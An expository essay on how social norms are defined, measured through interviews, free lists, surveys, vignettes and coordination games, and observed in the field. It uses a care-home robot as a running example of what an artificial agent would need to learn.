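# How social norms are learned, spread and differ between groups, and what this means for artificial agents

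## What a social norm is and what following one requires

A social norm is an informal rule of behaviour that people in a group follow because they believe that enough others follow it and think it should be followed. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a new member of staff at a care home who has to learn where to walk in the common room without disturbing the residents, when and how someone may change the television channel, and how people queue for snacks. No handbook covers these rules, so the newcomer learns them by watching others and noticing frowns and corrections, and colleagues expect this to happen reasonably fast. A care robot would face the same task, which current systems do unreliably. In *NormGym*'s simulated communities, the best large language model (an AI system trained on text to predict and produce language) finished its errand without breaking the hidden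 rule in 55.3% of trials. Later sections use the care home as a running example, with invented details.

### Bicchieri's definition

Neither regular behaviour nor personal opinion is enough to define a social norm. A definition based on regular behaviour would include brushing one's teeth but exclude a rule that people take pains to dodge. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported that the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers, mended leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer help and leave them owing a favour. A duty to reciprocate shaped their behaviour even though they arranged their lives to avoid ever having to fulfil it. A definition based on opinions does little better, because people often act against their own opinions when they think others disagree.

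The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, the first chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society*, builds the definition out of beliefs and preferences instead. Take a rule R, a type of situation S and a population P. R is a social norm in P if a large enough part of P knows that R exists and applies in S, and prefers to conform to it there on condition that they hold two beliefs:

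- an empirical expectation, the belief that a large enough part of P conforms to R in situations of type S; and
- a normative expectation, the belief that a large enough part of P expects them to conform. (Some people need more before they go along: they must also believe that those others want them to conform and may reward or punish them.)

This is a conditional preference. If either belief is missing, the person no longer wants to conform. A norm can therefore exist while nobody follows it, because enough people would conform if they believed others would, but they do not believe it. How many others count as enough varies from person to person. Bicchieri's later, shorter version, quoted in *Diagnosing norms and norm change in rural Bangladesh*, refers to a majority of one's "reference network", the people whose conduct and opinions matter to the choice. For example, a night nurse may care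 a good deal what the residents think about the television and not at all what the day shift thinks.

The second belief matters because Bicchieri reserves the term for situations in which private and common interests conflict. Her model is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and leaves the cooperator with 0. A player scores higher by defecting whatever the other does, so two selfish players end up with 1 each. If a norm of cooperation exists and a player holds both expectations, she ranks mutual cooperation first, then mutual defection, then defecting alone, and cooperating alone last. She now does best by matching the other player's choice. This turns the dilemma into a coordination game with two stable outcomes, and which one the players reach depends on their expectations.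 She cannot be sure that her partner sees the game as she does, so she cooperates only if she thinks it probable enough, and a defection lowers her estimate. Bicchieri uses this to explain a common laboratory result, in which cooperation starts high and falls steeply once some players defect.

Following a norm does not require deliberation. Bicchieri offers the definition as a rational reconstruction and thinks that most compliance is automatic, triggered by situational cues. The beliefs and preferences are dispositions, which a counterfactual question can reveal, such as whether a person would go on telling the truth after discovering that everyone else lies. This makes the account easier to apply to machines, because one can ask whether a robot's conduct would change if the group's conduct and opinions changed, without first settling whether it really has beliefs. A robot with a fixed instruction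 never to touch the remote control before six o'clock complies with the residents' norm but does not follow it in Bicchieri's sense, because it would keep obeying the instruction after the residents had dropped the rule.

### Beliefs about a group and facts about it

*A structured approach to a diagnostic of collective practices* (Bicchieri, Lindemans and Jiang, 2014) sorts the relevant beliefs by whether they concern other people and whether they concern what ought to be done. In the television example, the beliefs might be sorted like this.

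| | Not about other people's conduct or views | About other people's conduct or views |
|---|---|---|
| What is the case | Factual belief: a sudden change of channel confuses some residents | Empirical expectation: most people here ask before changing it |
| What ought to be done | Personal normative belief: one ought to ask | Normative expectation: most people here think I ought to ask |

Social psychologists tend to use a different pair of terms, which come largely from Robert Cialdini. A descriptive norm is what people in a group commonly do, and an injunctive norm is what they commonly approve or disapprove of. Turner, Nielsen and Collier-Baker (2014), in *Groups' Actions Trump Injunctive Reaction in an Incidental Observation by Young Children*, give the example of a cinema where everyone thinks littering is wrong but most people litter. The two norms also differ for organ donation, which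 many people admire but far fewer register for, as *Behavioral contagion on social media* notes.

The two vocabularies fit together if one keeps the level straight. Cialdini's terms describe the group. Bicchieri's describe what one person believes about the group, so that an empirical expectation is a belief about the descriptive norm and a normative expectation is a belief about the injunctive norm. Such beliefs can be wrong, and sometimes nearly everyone is wrong in the same direction. Pluralistic ignorance is the state in which most members privately reject a norm but believe that most others accept it. (Bicchieri also uses "descriptive norm" more narrowly, for a rule such as a fashion that people follow on empirical expectations alone. From here on the term has Cialdini's sense.)

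Pluralistic ignorance also separates Bicchieri from her main rivals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes the view of Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood that a principle is a norm in a group if a significant proportion of members personally hold a supporting attitude and a significant proportion know that they do. On this view, the principle is a norm because members can hold one another accountable for following it. In one of Bicchieri's examples, women who dislike wearing the veil each believe that the others think they ought to wear it, and they all wear it. Bicchieri counts this as a social norm. If the private dislike is general, it seems not to be one on the rival account, because the supporting attitudes are missing and so nobody can know of them. A newcomer faces the same pressure whether or not the others privately support the practice, which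 is a reason to prefer Bicchieri's version when the aim is to predict what a group will do and resent.

### Habits, conventions, moral rules and laws

People in Pittsburgh wear coats in winter because it is cold. They also expect one another to, but those expectations don't affect anyone's decision. This is a shared habit rather than a social norm, because each person would wear a coat even if nobody else did. Tipping is harder to classify because it can look like a habit or a private code, as when a driver tips without much thought at a roadside diner she will never visit again, with nobody to impress. But Bicchieri observes that the same person may leave nothing in a foreign country, where it is less clear which norm applies. If tipping were merely a habit, we would expect her to tip there too.

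Conventions depend on expectations, but self-interest is enough to sustain them. A trader on a stock exchange floor who ignores the agreed hand signals loses a sale, and nobody thinks the worse of her. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* also makes this distinction. Empirical expectations may be enough where interests align, but a rule that requires some sacrifice from its followers needs the support of normative expectations. Driving on the right is hard to classify. Bicchieri and colleagues call it a convention, because drivers do not want to crash. In her earlier chapter, Bicchieri pointed out that a reckless driver endangers other people, who blame him for it, and that conventions of this kind tend to grow into full social norms. These claims are compatible if, as she accepts, the same rule can be a convention to some people and a social norm to others. For example,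 casual dress on Fridays is optional in an office, but a Los Angeles gang may punish a member who wears the wrong clothes.

A rule counts as moral if people stay committed to it even when others break it. Most people would not start killing those they dislike on learning that their neighbours had. Bicchieri concedes in a footnote that even this commitment can give way, citing the testimony of concentration camp survivors. Many psychologists count fairness as moral, but Bicchieri counts it as social because the value of a fairness rule lies in people generally following it. *Differentiating Social and Moral Norms in Perceived Internalization* (Deutchman and Yang, 2026) asked 535 people to rate eight behaviours from one of five domains: convention, fairness, harm, generosity or purity. Participants rated how far people would act from inner motives, how much the behaviour mattered, and how far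 reputation would sway them. Rules about harm were generally rated the most internalized and conventions the least. This suggests that moral and social norms differ more by degree than by kind, and Deutchman and Yang note that people have thoroughly internalized the convention of saying "please". Their evidence is indirect, since they collected self-reports and did not change what participants believed about others. They also dropped half of the planned reputation questions because the answers were inconsistent with one another.

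Unlike laws, social norms have no official text or formal penalties, and the two can diverge widely. A state may forbid bribery, and many citizens may sincerely condemn it, while bribes continue and people tolerate them. Someone who knew only the law and a citizen's convictions could not predict whether that citizen would pay. Similarly, a care home's written policy may let any resident choose the television channel when in practice everyone defers to the woman who has lived there longest, so a robot that relied on the policy would misjudge whose choice to follow.

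Watching a practice does not show whether it is a social norm. Bicchieri and colleagues show that child marriage could result from parents' separate calculations of cost, from custom, from a moral conviction about chastity, from seeing other families do it, or from a social norm. If cost drives the practice, ending it requires changing the incentives. If it is a social norm, the whole reference network has to abandon it together, because no family will want to go first.

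### How conditional are people in fact?

This account depends on conditional preference, and *Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) casts some doubt on it. In a series of online experiments with 14,034 participants, people moved a circle across a screen past a red light while their starting money shrank every second. The instructions stated a rule, to wait for green, and explained that moving fast earned the most. Participants acted alone and anonymously, breaking the rule hurt nobody, and waiting cost about half of the money. Even so, 70% waited, or 58% when participants first had to answer questions that drew their attention to the cost.

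To see how much of this depended on other people, the researchers asked a further 158 participants what they would do at five levels of disapproval among others, and 159 what they would do at five levels of compliance. On average, people's answers did depend on others. The share who would wait rose from 35% at the lowest level of disapproval to 56% at the highest, and from 29% at the lowest level of compliance to 56% at the highest. Individual answers were much more mixed.

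| Response | As others' disapproval rises | As others' compliance rises |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the rule | 19% | 20% |
| Never follows it | 29% | 34% |
| Follows above some threshold | 30% | 31% |
| No steady pattern | 22% | 15% |

Only about three in ten, then, answered as textbook conditional followers. This does not refute Bicchieri's definition, which requires only a large enough part of the population to follow conditionally. She also requires both expectations to be present, while the experiment varied one at a time. But a rule can evidently get much of its support from people who would follow it regardless. It is uncertain how far this applies to unwritten rules. The experimenter announced the rule, so some of the unconditional obedience may be deference to an explicit instruction. The newcomer in the common room receives no such instruction.

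### Sanctions, metanorms and normative competence

A sanction is any response that penalizes a violation, from a look or a joke to exclusion from the group. Sanctions are a newcomer's most direct evidence that a rule exists, but they don't reliably show why people follow it. Bicchieri lists fear of punishment, the wish to please, and the acceptance that other people's expectations are reasonable. The last of these can motivate people even when nobody is looking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that some norms carry no sanctions. If nobody in a common room is ever reprimanded, there may be no rules, or everybody may be following them.

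Punishing people also burdens whoever does it. The political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed that groups overcome this with metanorms, which tell members to punish violators. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that something must then uphold the metanorm. The term is also useful more broadly for any norm about how to respond to someone who breaks a norm. For example, staff might tease a resident who jumps the snack queue but leave it to the manager to deal with a visitor who does the same. A robot that followed the queueing norm itself could still offend people by calling out every offender by name.

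Normative competence is the ability to notice sanctions, work out which behaviour drew them and adjust one's conduct. Li and colleagues take the idea from work by their co-author Gillian Hadfield, and they accordingly define a norm as a public classification of behaviour as permissible or impermissible, backed by observable sanctions. This definition leaves out the expectations on which Bicchieri bases her account. That makes it easier to apply to machines, which can detect a reprimand but not an expectation. However, it does not distinguish people who would stop complying if others stopped from people who would not. Li and colleagues also use arbitrary norms, which are enforced rules with no evident purpose (some papers call them "silly rules"), so that a model cannot succeed by recalling ordinary good manners.

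### What a designer has to find out

Anyone who builds an agent for the care home needs to know how people learn norms, how norms spread and change, and how they differ between groups and settings.

To learn norms, the agent could start by copying what most people do, as small children seem to. Turner and colleagues showed three-year-olds a video in which four adults opened a box by a slow method with pointless steps and a fifth used a quicker one. Depending on the version, the four reacted to the fifth with approval, disapproval or indifference. The children preferred the majority's method whatever the reaction, but with only 11 children in each condition, the study could have missed a modest effect of the reaction. Many norms forbid things, however, and when everyone refrains from staring at strangers, the agent has nothing to copy. Bicchieri thinks that people learn such rules by trial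 and error, but in a care home the residents would suffer from the agent's mistakes.

How a norm spreads determines how fast an agent's knowledge of it goes out of date, so no single retraining schedule would suit every norm. Rules that rest on expectations can disappear abruptly once the expectations shift, as did the rule that let people smoke in public without asking. Others persist despite doing great harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of corruption, which can bring a society close to collapse without provoking reform. Bicchieri conjectures that norms about private behaviour last longest, because nobody sees the violations, and then decay quickly once people learn how common the violations are.

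In Bicchieri's definition, a rule is a norm only for a population P and a type of situation S, so knowledge of a norm may not apply in another group or setting. A duty to return favours may lapse when the favour was a bribe, and donor organs and university places are allocated by different rules. In the care home, the custom of asking before changing the channel might hold in the common room but not in the bedrooms, and might lapse on the evening of a cup final. A sister home across town may never have had the custom, and the robot could not learn that from anything it observed in the first home.

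## Finding out a group's norms by interview and questionnaire

The two expectations in Bicchieri's definition are beliefs, so anyone who wants to know whether a care home has a norm about the television has to ask people about them at some point. A questionnaire written too early will cover only the rules the investigator has already thought of. It makes sense to choose the group and the behaviour first, then hold open interviews and perhaps focus groups, and then collect free lists, in which people name every rule that comes to mind. The answers supply wording and details for vignettes, which are short descriptions of situations. A questionnaire then measures what members expect of one another, and a last round with varied vignettes tests whether those expectations affect what people would do.

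### Choosing the group and starting to talk

The investigator may not know at the start who belongs to the group, and Bicchieri and colleagues treat membership as an empirical question. A villager's reference network might include the elders, the religious leaders and some relatives who live far away. In the care home, the investigator could begin with everybody who works in the common room and ask each of them whose annoyance they would mind. The behaviour being studied should also be narrow enough to count. Two observers are much more likely to agree on whether someone asked before changing the channel than on whether she was "considerate".

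"Do people here ask before changing the channel?" is a leading question, because it suggests that asking is expected. "What happened the last time somebody changed the channel?" is less leading, and the answer may bring up something the investigator would not have thought to ask about, such as a rule that applies only to visitors. Focus groups are useful because members correct one another and argue about exceptions. But they also speak in front of colleagues whose opinions they worry about, so a carer who privately finds a rule silly may well defend it. Collecting opinions privately, one person at a time, before the group meets is safer.

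Translation can merge a question about what people do with one about what they think one should do. This can happen when the translator uses a phrase like the English "we don't do that here", which covers both. For *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms*, Lew-Levy, Maurits and colleagues (2026) asked 66 adults in the Republic of the Congo how they had learned to share. They translated their scripts into Yaka and Lingala and then back again. Translating back would reveal that two questions had merged, but not that an accurate question was rude or baffling in the new language, so a few native speakers should try the questions out first.

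### Free lists and Smith's salience

A free list starts from a single prompt, such as "What would people here object to if a colleague did it in the common room?" Keddem, Barg and Frasso (2021) base their advice in *Practical Guidance for Studies Using Freelisting Interviews* on 16 health studies. They suggest starting with a practice question, such as naming animals, because few people are used to answering in lists. About 20 interviews are usually enough for a homogeneous group, and a comparison needs about 20 in each group. The interviewer writes down the informant's own words in the order they are given.

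The order matters for the usual summary statistic, Smith's salience. In a list of length L, the item in position R scores

(L − R + 1) / L

so the first item scores 1 and the last scores 1/L. The investigator then averages an item's scores over all informants, counting zero for anyone who did not name it. Suppose that one carer lists "changing the channel without asking" first of four items, a second carer lists it second of four, and a third does not mention it. The scores are 1, 0.75 and 0, and the salience is 0.58. Keddem and colleagues print the formula without the "+ 1", which would give 0.42 here and would score the last item on every list as if nobody had named it. Purzycki and Jamieson-Lane (2017), in *AnthroTools*, which describes a free software package for this kind of analysis, include the 1. Anyone comparing scores from different studies should check which version each one used.

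An item averages 0.5 if half the informants put it first and the rest never mention it, and also if everybody puts it third of four. The first pattern might mean that the home has two camps, so it is worth also reporting how many people named each item. Informants who give longer lists count for more, because the scores in a list of length L add up to (L + 1)/2, which is 5 for someone who names nine rules and 2 for someone who names three. *Food Salience and the Nutrition Transition in Kiribati*, which collected lists from 399 people, rescaled each person's scores to add up to 1. To decide which items to keep, it plotted the scores from highest to lowest and cut the list where the curve flattened. With 20 informants, the exact ranking near the cut will not be reliable. Major-Smith and Purzycki, in *Modeling Uncertainty around Free-list Cultural Salience Scores*, recommend resampling the informants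 many times to see how much the scores change.

Salience measures how readily a rule comes to mind, not how strongly people feel about it. Nobody in the care home is likely to list the rule against undressing in the common room, because nobody breaks it. A rule that people often break may score higher than a stricter one that they always keep. Informants also leave things out because they forget or do not realise that they should list everything, as Brewer (2002) notes in *Supplementary Interviewing Techniques to Maximize Output in Free Listing Tasks*. Broad topics make this worse. *Considerations for Collecting Freelists in the Field* (2005) recommends successive lists for them, so a carer might first list common-room activities and then the rules for each.

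Researchers have to decide which answers mean the same thing before they can calculate a score. Keddem and colleagues do this in rounds, first merging grammatical forms ("smell" and "smells"), then synonyms, then related ideas. The last round is risky with norms because it can merge different rules, such as "ask before changing the channel" and "ask Mrs Hall before changing the channel". A robot given only the first might ask the wrong person. Merging can also leave the same item twice on one person's list, which Purzycki and Jamieson-Lane's package can handle by counting only the first mention.

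A second coder provides some protection. For *Parental perspectives on children's social learning in four cultures*, a second researcher coded a tenth of each community's answers and agreed with the first researcher 85% of the time. For *Witchcraft, Envy, and Norm Enforcement in Mauritius*, two coders coded the answers without knowing which experimental condition each came from. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but the confidence interval was wide, from 0.56 to 0.94.

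A language model can also code answers or conduct the interview, but it needs at least the same checks. Two runs of one model are a poor substitute for two coders, since they are likely to make the same mistakes. The most useful entries on a list of norms are often the local oddities, and a model trained on a lot of ordinary text may code an odd rule as a familiar one, in which case Mrs Hall would disappear from the data. A model that offers examples while interviewing is asking leading questions. A reasonable test would be to ask people who know the home to code or interview a random subset without seeing the model's results, and then to examine each disagreement as well as the overall rate of disagreement.

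Free lists can also show that the investigator has drawn the group too widely. Cultural consensus analysis, a statistical method often used with them, tests whether the agreement between informants fits a single shared set of answers. It divides the share of agreement explained by the strongest common pattern by the share explained by the next strongest. Keddem and colleagues take a ratio below three to one as a sign that the group has more than one "correct" answer. If the day and night shifts together gave a ratio this low, it would be better to study them separately.

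### Bicchieri's questions

Organisations that try to end harmful practices often run surveys of knowledge, attitudes and practices. Bicchieri and colleagues object that these surveys cover facts, personal opinions and behaviour but usually leave out what people expect of one another. They propose a minimum of five questions and illustrate them with child marriage. The third column of this table adapts the questions to the care home.

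| What the question measures | Child marriage | Television |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | At what age did your daughters marry? | Did you ask, the last time you changed the channel? |
| Practical reasons | What does a father gain or lose by an early wedding? | What does a carer gain or lose by asking first? |
| Empirical expectation | Of 100 married women aged 18 to 25 here, how many married before 18? | Of your 40 colleagues, how many ask first? |
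| Personal normative belief | Is it good that some girls marry before 18? | Should a carer ask first? |
| Normative expectation | Of 100 men here aged 40 or over, how many think it is good? | Of your 40 colleagues, how many think a carer should ask first? |

Strong practical reasons or personal beliefs among the fathers suggest that child marriage has an explanation other than a norm, such as cost, custom or moral conviction. If both are weak but fathers consistently think that most others marry their daughters off early, child marriage is probably some kind of norm. If they also think that others approve of it, it is probably a social norm. Bicchieri and colleagues call these diagnoses provisional, because a father can have several motives and the questions do not show which of them affects his decision.

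The fourth and fifth questions have to use matching wording so that the investigator can compare what people think with what others believe they think. If the survey asked men whether early marriage is good, and then asked how many of their neighbours think a father has a duty to arrange it as soon as possible, the investigator couldn't check the guesses against the answers.

This comparison depends on honest answers, and people often give the answer they think will please. Where the state has outlawed child marriage and charities campaign against it, a father may say what the charity wants to hear or what his neighbours want to hear. In the second case, his "personal" opinion only repeats his guess about what his neighbours think, so the survey cannot detect pluralistic ignorance. Care-home staff might similarly repeat the written policy if they suspect the manager will read the forms. Questions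 about other people are less likely to have this problem, but villagers may still want to make their village look good.

Bicchieri and colleagues consider several remedies and find most of them awkward. Connecting people to a fake lie detector, for example, means deceiving them and carrying a convincing machine into the field. They think a coin toss is more promising. Each respondent tosses a coin in secret, says "yes" if it lands tails, and tells the truth if it lands heads. A "yes" then doesn't reveal what that person thinks. Only people whose honest answer is "no" say "no", and about half of them will, so the investigator doubles the number of noes to estimate how many people hold that view. If 28 of 40 carers think there is no duty to ask, about 14 should say "no". But the number could easily be as low as 9 or as high as 19 by chance, which would give an estimate anywhere from 18 to 38.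 The method is therefore too crude for one care home, though it works for a district survey.

Honest respondents may also guess carelessly about others, or assume that others agree with them. Rewarding correct guesses gives them a reason to think harder. For villages, Bicchieri and colleagues suggest a prize such as a pound of dried figs. The evidence that rewards help is mixed. One study of a public goods game found that guesses were more accurate with payment, but other work found little difference. Rewards also cannot correct dishonest answers to the matching question. If colleagues told the investigator what the manager wanted to hear, the prize would go to whoever predicted those answers.

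Bicchieri and Alex Chavez used paid guesses in a laboratory bargaining game. One player proposed how to divide $10, and the other could reject the proposal, leaving both with nothing. Proposers could offer an even split, keep $8, or flip a coin to choose between the two. On average, they guessed that 79% of responders would consider the coin flip fair, but only 52% did. About half of the proposers thought that most responders would reject an outright $8 to $2 proposal, but only a quarter of responders did. Even paid guesses about people in the same experiment can therefore be quite inaccurate.

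### Paying people to agree

Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, devised a way to pay people for reporting a norm instead of an opinion. Each participant read about a situation and rated every available action on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". The experimenters then picked an action at random and paid a bonus of $5 or $10 to everyone whose rating of it matched the most common one in the session. In this coordination game, a participant does best by giving the rating she thinks the others will give, whatever her own view. The experimenters left out a neutral midpoint because participants might have chosen it just as an easy way to match each other.

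The 199 participants, recruited in Pittsburgh and Michigan, rated the choices in one of two versions of the dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide money with an anonymous stranger. In the standard version, the decider starts with $10 and can give some away. In the "bully" version, both start with $5, and the decider can give or take up to $5. The possible outcomes are the same, but people rated most of the selfish outcomes as worse when the decider reached them by taking money. These are the average ratings for some of the choices, on a scale from −1 to 1.

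| Final amounts (decider, recipient) | Standard version | Bully version |
|---|---|---|
| $10, $0 | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| $8, $2 | −0.44 | −0.67 |
| $6, $4 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| $5, $5 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

To turn ratings into predictions, Krupka and Weber assume that a person values an action a at

u(a) = V(π(a)) + γN(a)

where π(a) is the money she gets, V is what that money is worth to her, N(a) is the action's rating and γ is how much she cares about norms. In the bully version the moderately selfish choices lose the most approval. It follows that more people should split the money equally there, and that those who do not should be more likely to take everything.

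A separate group of 106 students then made the choice with real money, and both predictions held. Leaving aside the few who gave away more than half, 17% split equally in the standard version and 37% in the bully version. Among those who kept more than half, the share who kept everything rose from 40% to 52%. These students had never seen the rating task, so they cannot have been matching their behaviour to their own earlier ratings.

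Krupka and Weber also estimated how much compliance was worth to the average decider. Choosing an action with the best possible rating instead of the worst was worth $5.66, and data from two earlier experiments gave estimates of $5.68 and $2.67. They describe the figure as fairly constant at around $5, although the last estimate is only about half that. When deciders in one of the earlier experiments could leave with the $10 before the recipient learned that there was anything to share, average sharing fell by about half. Raters had scored leaving this way at −0.07 and staying and keeping everything at −0.82, so the rating evidently depends on the action as well as on who ends up with the money.

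The method is quite easy to use in a workplace. Staff could rate how appropriate it is to change the channel with and without asking, and earn a voucher if their ratings match their colleagues'. Stephen Burks and Erin Krupka used a similar method at a financial firm. They found that advisers and their supervisors had different ideas of proper conduct towards clients, and that these mismatches were associated with dissatisfaction at work. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015), in a paper also called *Identifying social norms using coordination games*, collected ratings of dictator-game giving from deciders, recipients and uninvolved people, and found that a rater's role made no difference to the ratings.

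The method has two drawbacks for the care home. Staff might coordinate on the written policy simply because everyone has read it. The method also deliberately excludes private opinions, so if all the carers privately thought asking was pointless but believed the others insisted on it, they would all rate not asking as inappropriate. This would be a correct report of the norm, but it wouldn't show that the carers were wrong about each other's support for it.

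### A survey of 40 carers

Suppose all 40 staff at the care home answer three questions in private. Thirty-four say that most of their colleagues ask before changing the channel, 31 say that most colleagues think one should ask, and 12 say that they themselves think one should ask.

Both expectations are widespread. At least 25 of the 40 people must hold both, because 34 and 31 add up to 65, which is 25 more than 40. The number could be as high as 31, so the investigator should count the individuals who hold both and not rely on the totals. If the answers are honest, the 31 are also mistaken, since only 30% of the staff (12 people) think that one should ask. At least 19 of the 31 therefore attribute to their colleagues an opinion that they do not hold themselves.

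This falls a little short of pluralistic ignorance, because the 28 people who did not say that one should ask may dislike the rule or may not care either way. A yes-or-no question doesn't distinguish between these two groups, but adding a third option, "it doesn't matter", would.

The survey also does not show whether anyone actually asks, or why. Thirty-four people believe that most of their colleagues do, but they might all be repeating what they heard in their first week. Some carers may ask because a sudden change upsets certain residents, and they would continue even if every colleague stopped. Others may ask out of habit. The answers to the three questions do not show how many carers have the conditional preference that Bicchieri's definition requires. The survey also did not include the residents, although the television belongs to them.

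### Students who thought everyone else was comfortable

The best-known real case of such a gap comes from four studies of student drinking at Princeton University, which Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller published in 1993. They asked students how comfortable they felt with the drinking habits on campus and how comfortable they thought the average student felt. *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students* (Schroeder and Prentice, 1998) summarizes the finding that most students believed their peers were uniformly more comfortable than they were. The students cannot have been right as a group, because the average student's comfort is the average of everyone's own comfort.

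The gap appeared in all four studies. In the second, students also thought that their friends were more comfortable than they themselves were, so they misjudged even people they knew. The third study followed students through a semester and found that men's own attitudes moved towards what they wrongly took to be the norm, while women's did not. In the fourth, students who believed that they were out of step with the others also showed more signs of alienation from the university, although the difference was imaginary. A mistaken belief about a norm can therefore change at least some people's private opinions to match it, and an investigator who arrived after that would find genuine support for the norm.

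Part of the gap may exist because students understated their own comfort to the researchers while describing everyone else's accurately. The Society Pages, a sociology site, raises this possibility about a later survey, in which 21.1% of students reported drinking on 10 to 29 occasions in the past month, but respondents thought that more than half of students drank that often. The shift in men's attitudes over the semester is harder to explain this way, though they might have become more candid as they settled in. The same doubt applies to the 12 carers. A carer who thinks that asking is fussy but polite might say in private that it is unnecessary and still be annoyed when a colleague doesn't ask.

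### The vignette that would settle it

Bicchieri and colleagues expect that a father asked what he would do if his whole village turned against child marriage will reply that it hasn't and never will, so the question isn't useful. He can answer more easily about somebody else, and he is under less pressure to make himself look good. In their example, a respectable family wants its son to marry Mr Badji's daughter, who is 15 and still at school. Some respondents read that most girls in the village marry before 16, and others read that most finish school first. Other versions vary what the villagers say a good father does. The investigator can also find out whose views matter by attributing the opinion to other men, a mother-in-law or religious leaders.

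For the care home, the vignette might be about Marta, who has just started work at a home in another town. A few residents are half-watching a cookery programme, and she would like to put the tennis on. The vignette includes a sentence saying that the residents there do not get upset when the channel changes. Without it, some readers would picture a confused resident and others would not, and their answers would mix up kindness with the norm. Two more sentences state whether most of her colleagues ask first and whether most of them think a carer should. Respondents are then asked whether Marta asks the residents before changing the channel. The table shows the answers one would expect, depending on why people ask first.

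| Most colleagues ask first | Most think one should | If it is a social norm | If people just do what others do | If it is habit or conviction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| Yes | No | Does not ask | Asks | Asks |
| No | Yes | Does not ask | Does not ask | Asks |
| No | No | Does not ask | Does not ask | Asks |

Real answers will be less tidy, as they were in Gächter and colleagues' traffic-light experiment. But if most staff expect Marta to ask in the first version, and clearly fewer do in each of the other three, then many of them probably have the conditional preference that the survey could not show. Together with the 25 or more who hold both expectations, that would be good evidence of a social norm. The second version is the most informative for this home because it describes the home as it is, if the survey answers are accurate. If staff expect Marta to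 stop asking in that version, their own custom probably depends on a mistake about one another and could collapse once they discussed it, which anyone programming a robot for the home would want to know.

With 40 staff and four versions, only ten people would read each one, which is too few to detect anything but a very large difference. Giving everyone all four versions solves this but makes the purpose obvious. A compromise is to separately analyse the first version each person reads, then use the rest to see how individuals respond.

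The method assumes that people who predict what Marta will do are imagining what they would do in her place. Bicchieri and colleagues find some support for this in the false consensus effect, people's tendency to assume that others would act as they would themselves. But a carer who considers herself more independent than most might predict that Marta will conform without intending to conform herself. Bicchieri and Erte Xiao avoided this problem by changing people's real expectations. Before a dictator game with real money, they truthfully told some deciders that 60% of people in one earlier session had shared roughly equally, and told others that 60% in another session had kept nearly everything. The deciders' choices shifted accordingly. The care home's manager could similarly pin the survey results to the noticeboard and count how often people ask over the following month. She might well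 find that the norm had depended on a misunderstanding, but correcting the misunderstanding would have ended the norm.

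## Observing norms in the field

If the manager counts how often carers ask before changing the channel, she is doing a simple kind of field observation. Interviews cannot replace the count, because people leave out conduct that embarrasses them or is so routine that they no longer notice it. In the Congo Basin, researchers have seen adults teach in ways that people there did not report when asked. An observer also sees how people respond when someone breaks a norm, including who says nothing. She may even discover a rule that nobody listed because nobody had broken it until a visitor did.

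Unlike a list of rules, observation can also show which rules people care about and which they merely know. An observer writing in Metropolitics rode city buses and saw passengers disregard the rules on eating, drinking and listening to music. The same passengers gave up marked seats promptly and scolded anyone who was slow to make room for a wheelchair user.

### Interviews on the spot, checked against records

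In participant observation, the traditional method of anthropology, a researcher lives or works with a group for months and takes part in its daily life. A faster alternative is to interview people where they live about particular incidents, then check their accounts against other evidence. The law professor Robert Ellickson did this in Shasta County, California, for *Of Coase and Cattle* (1986), and expanded the work into a book in 1991. The economist Ronald Coase had imagined a farmer and a rancher who bargain over straying cattle, starting from their legal rights. In Shasta County, those rights depended on location. A cattle owner generally did not have to pay for accidental damage by his animals on unfenced land in "open range", but he did have to pay in "closed range". The county's elected supervisors could move the boundary between the two.

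Ellickson conducted 73 interviews, most of them in the summer of 1982, rather than living in the area for a long time. He talked to 28 landowners, and to judges, insurance adjusters, fence contractors and others likely to hear about disputes. He used no fixed questionnaire, and he never asked landowners about religion or money, to avoid a reputation for nosiness. Because many of the landowners lived close together, he often heard several versions of the same incident. He also searched court files and compared aerial photographs from 1973 and 1980 for changes in land use.

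The legal boundary made almost no difference to how neighbours settled disputes. Nearly everyone thought that an owner should keep his animals off other people's land, whatever the law said there. They also thought that the victim should put up with minor damage, telephone the owner and help to retrieve the animal. Ranchers sometimes fed a stray for months without asking for payment. Neighbours kept a rough mental account of favours and trespasses, and one man who lost six or seven tons of hay to stray cattle refused a replacement partly because he preferred to have their owner in his debt. People first gossiped about persistent offenders. Some then drove the cattle somewhere inconvenient or threatened to shoot them, and a few did shoot them, although this was a crime.

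Suing a neighbour was itself a violation of the norms. People who see themselves as good neighbours might say they never sue even if they do, but court records supported them. In most years nobody filed a private claim over stray livestock, and an adjuster for the company that insured most of the ranchers could not recall any rancher's claim for trespass damage in 20 years. The evidence for the stories about violence is much weaker, because it consists of what people told Ellickson. He acknowledges that his sample was small and not random, and he suspected a few landowners of changing their accounts of the past to look better. *Beastly Neighbors*, a law-review essay on his book, also notes passages where he accepts that the law has some effect on informal order.

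A care home has records comparable to the court files, such as its complaints book. The Shasta evidence suggests that an empty complaints book doesn't mean nobody minds anything. Perhaps people don't complain in writing because doing so would be a worse offence than changing the television channel.

### Writing down what people say to each other

An investigator who can stay longer can record the sanctions themselves, many of which are talk. In *Norm Enforcement among the Ju/'hoansi Bushmen*, Polly Wiessner (2005) analysed 308 conversations from her field notes on this southern African people, most of whom lived mainly by hunting and gathering when she began. She made about half the notes in 1974 and the rest in 1996 and 1997. She set aside blocks of three or four hours and took notes on every conversation among more than three people, however trivial. She recorded the topic, setting, participants,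 and any praise or criticism. When there was praise or criticism, she also noted who started it, who the target was, who joined in, and what happened over the following days, weeks or months.

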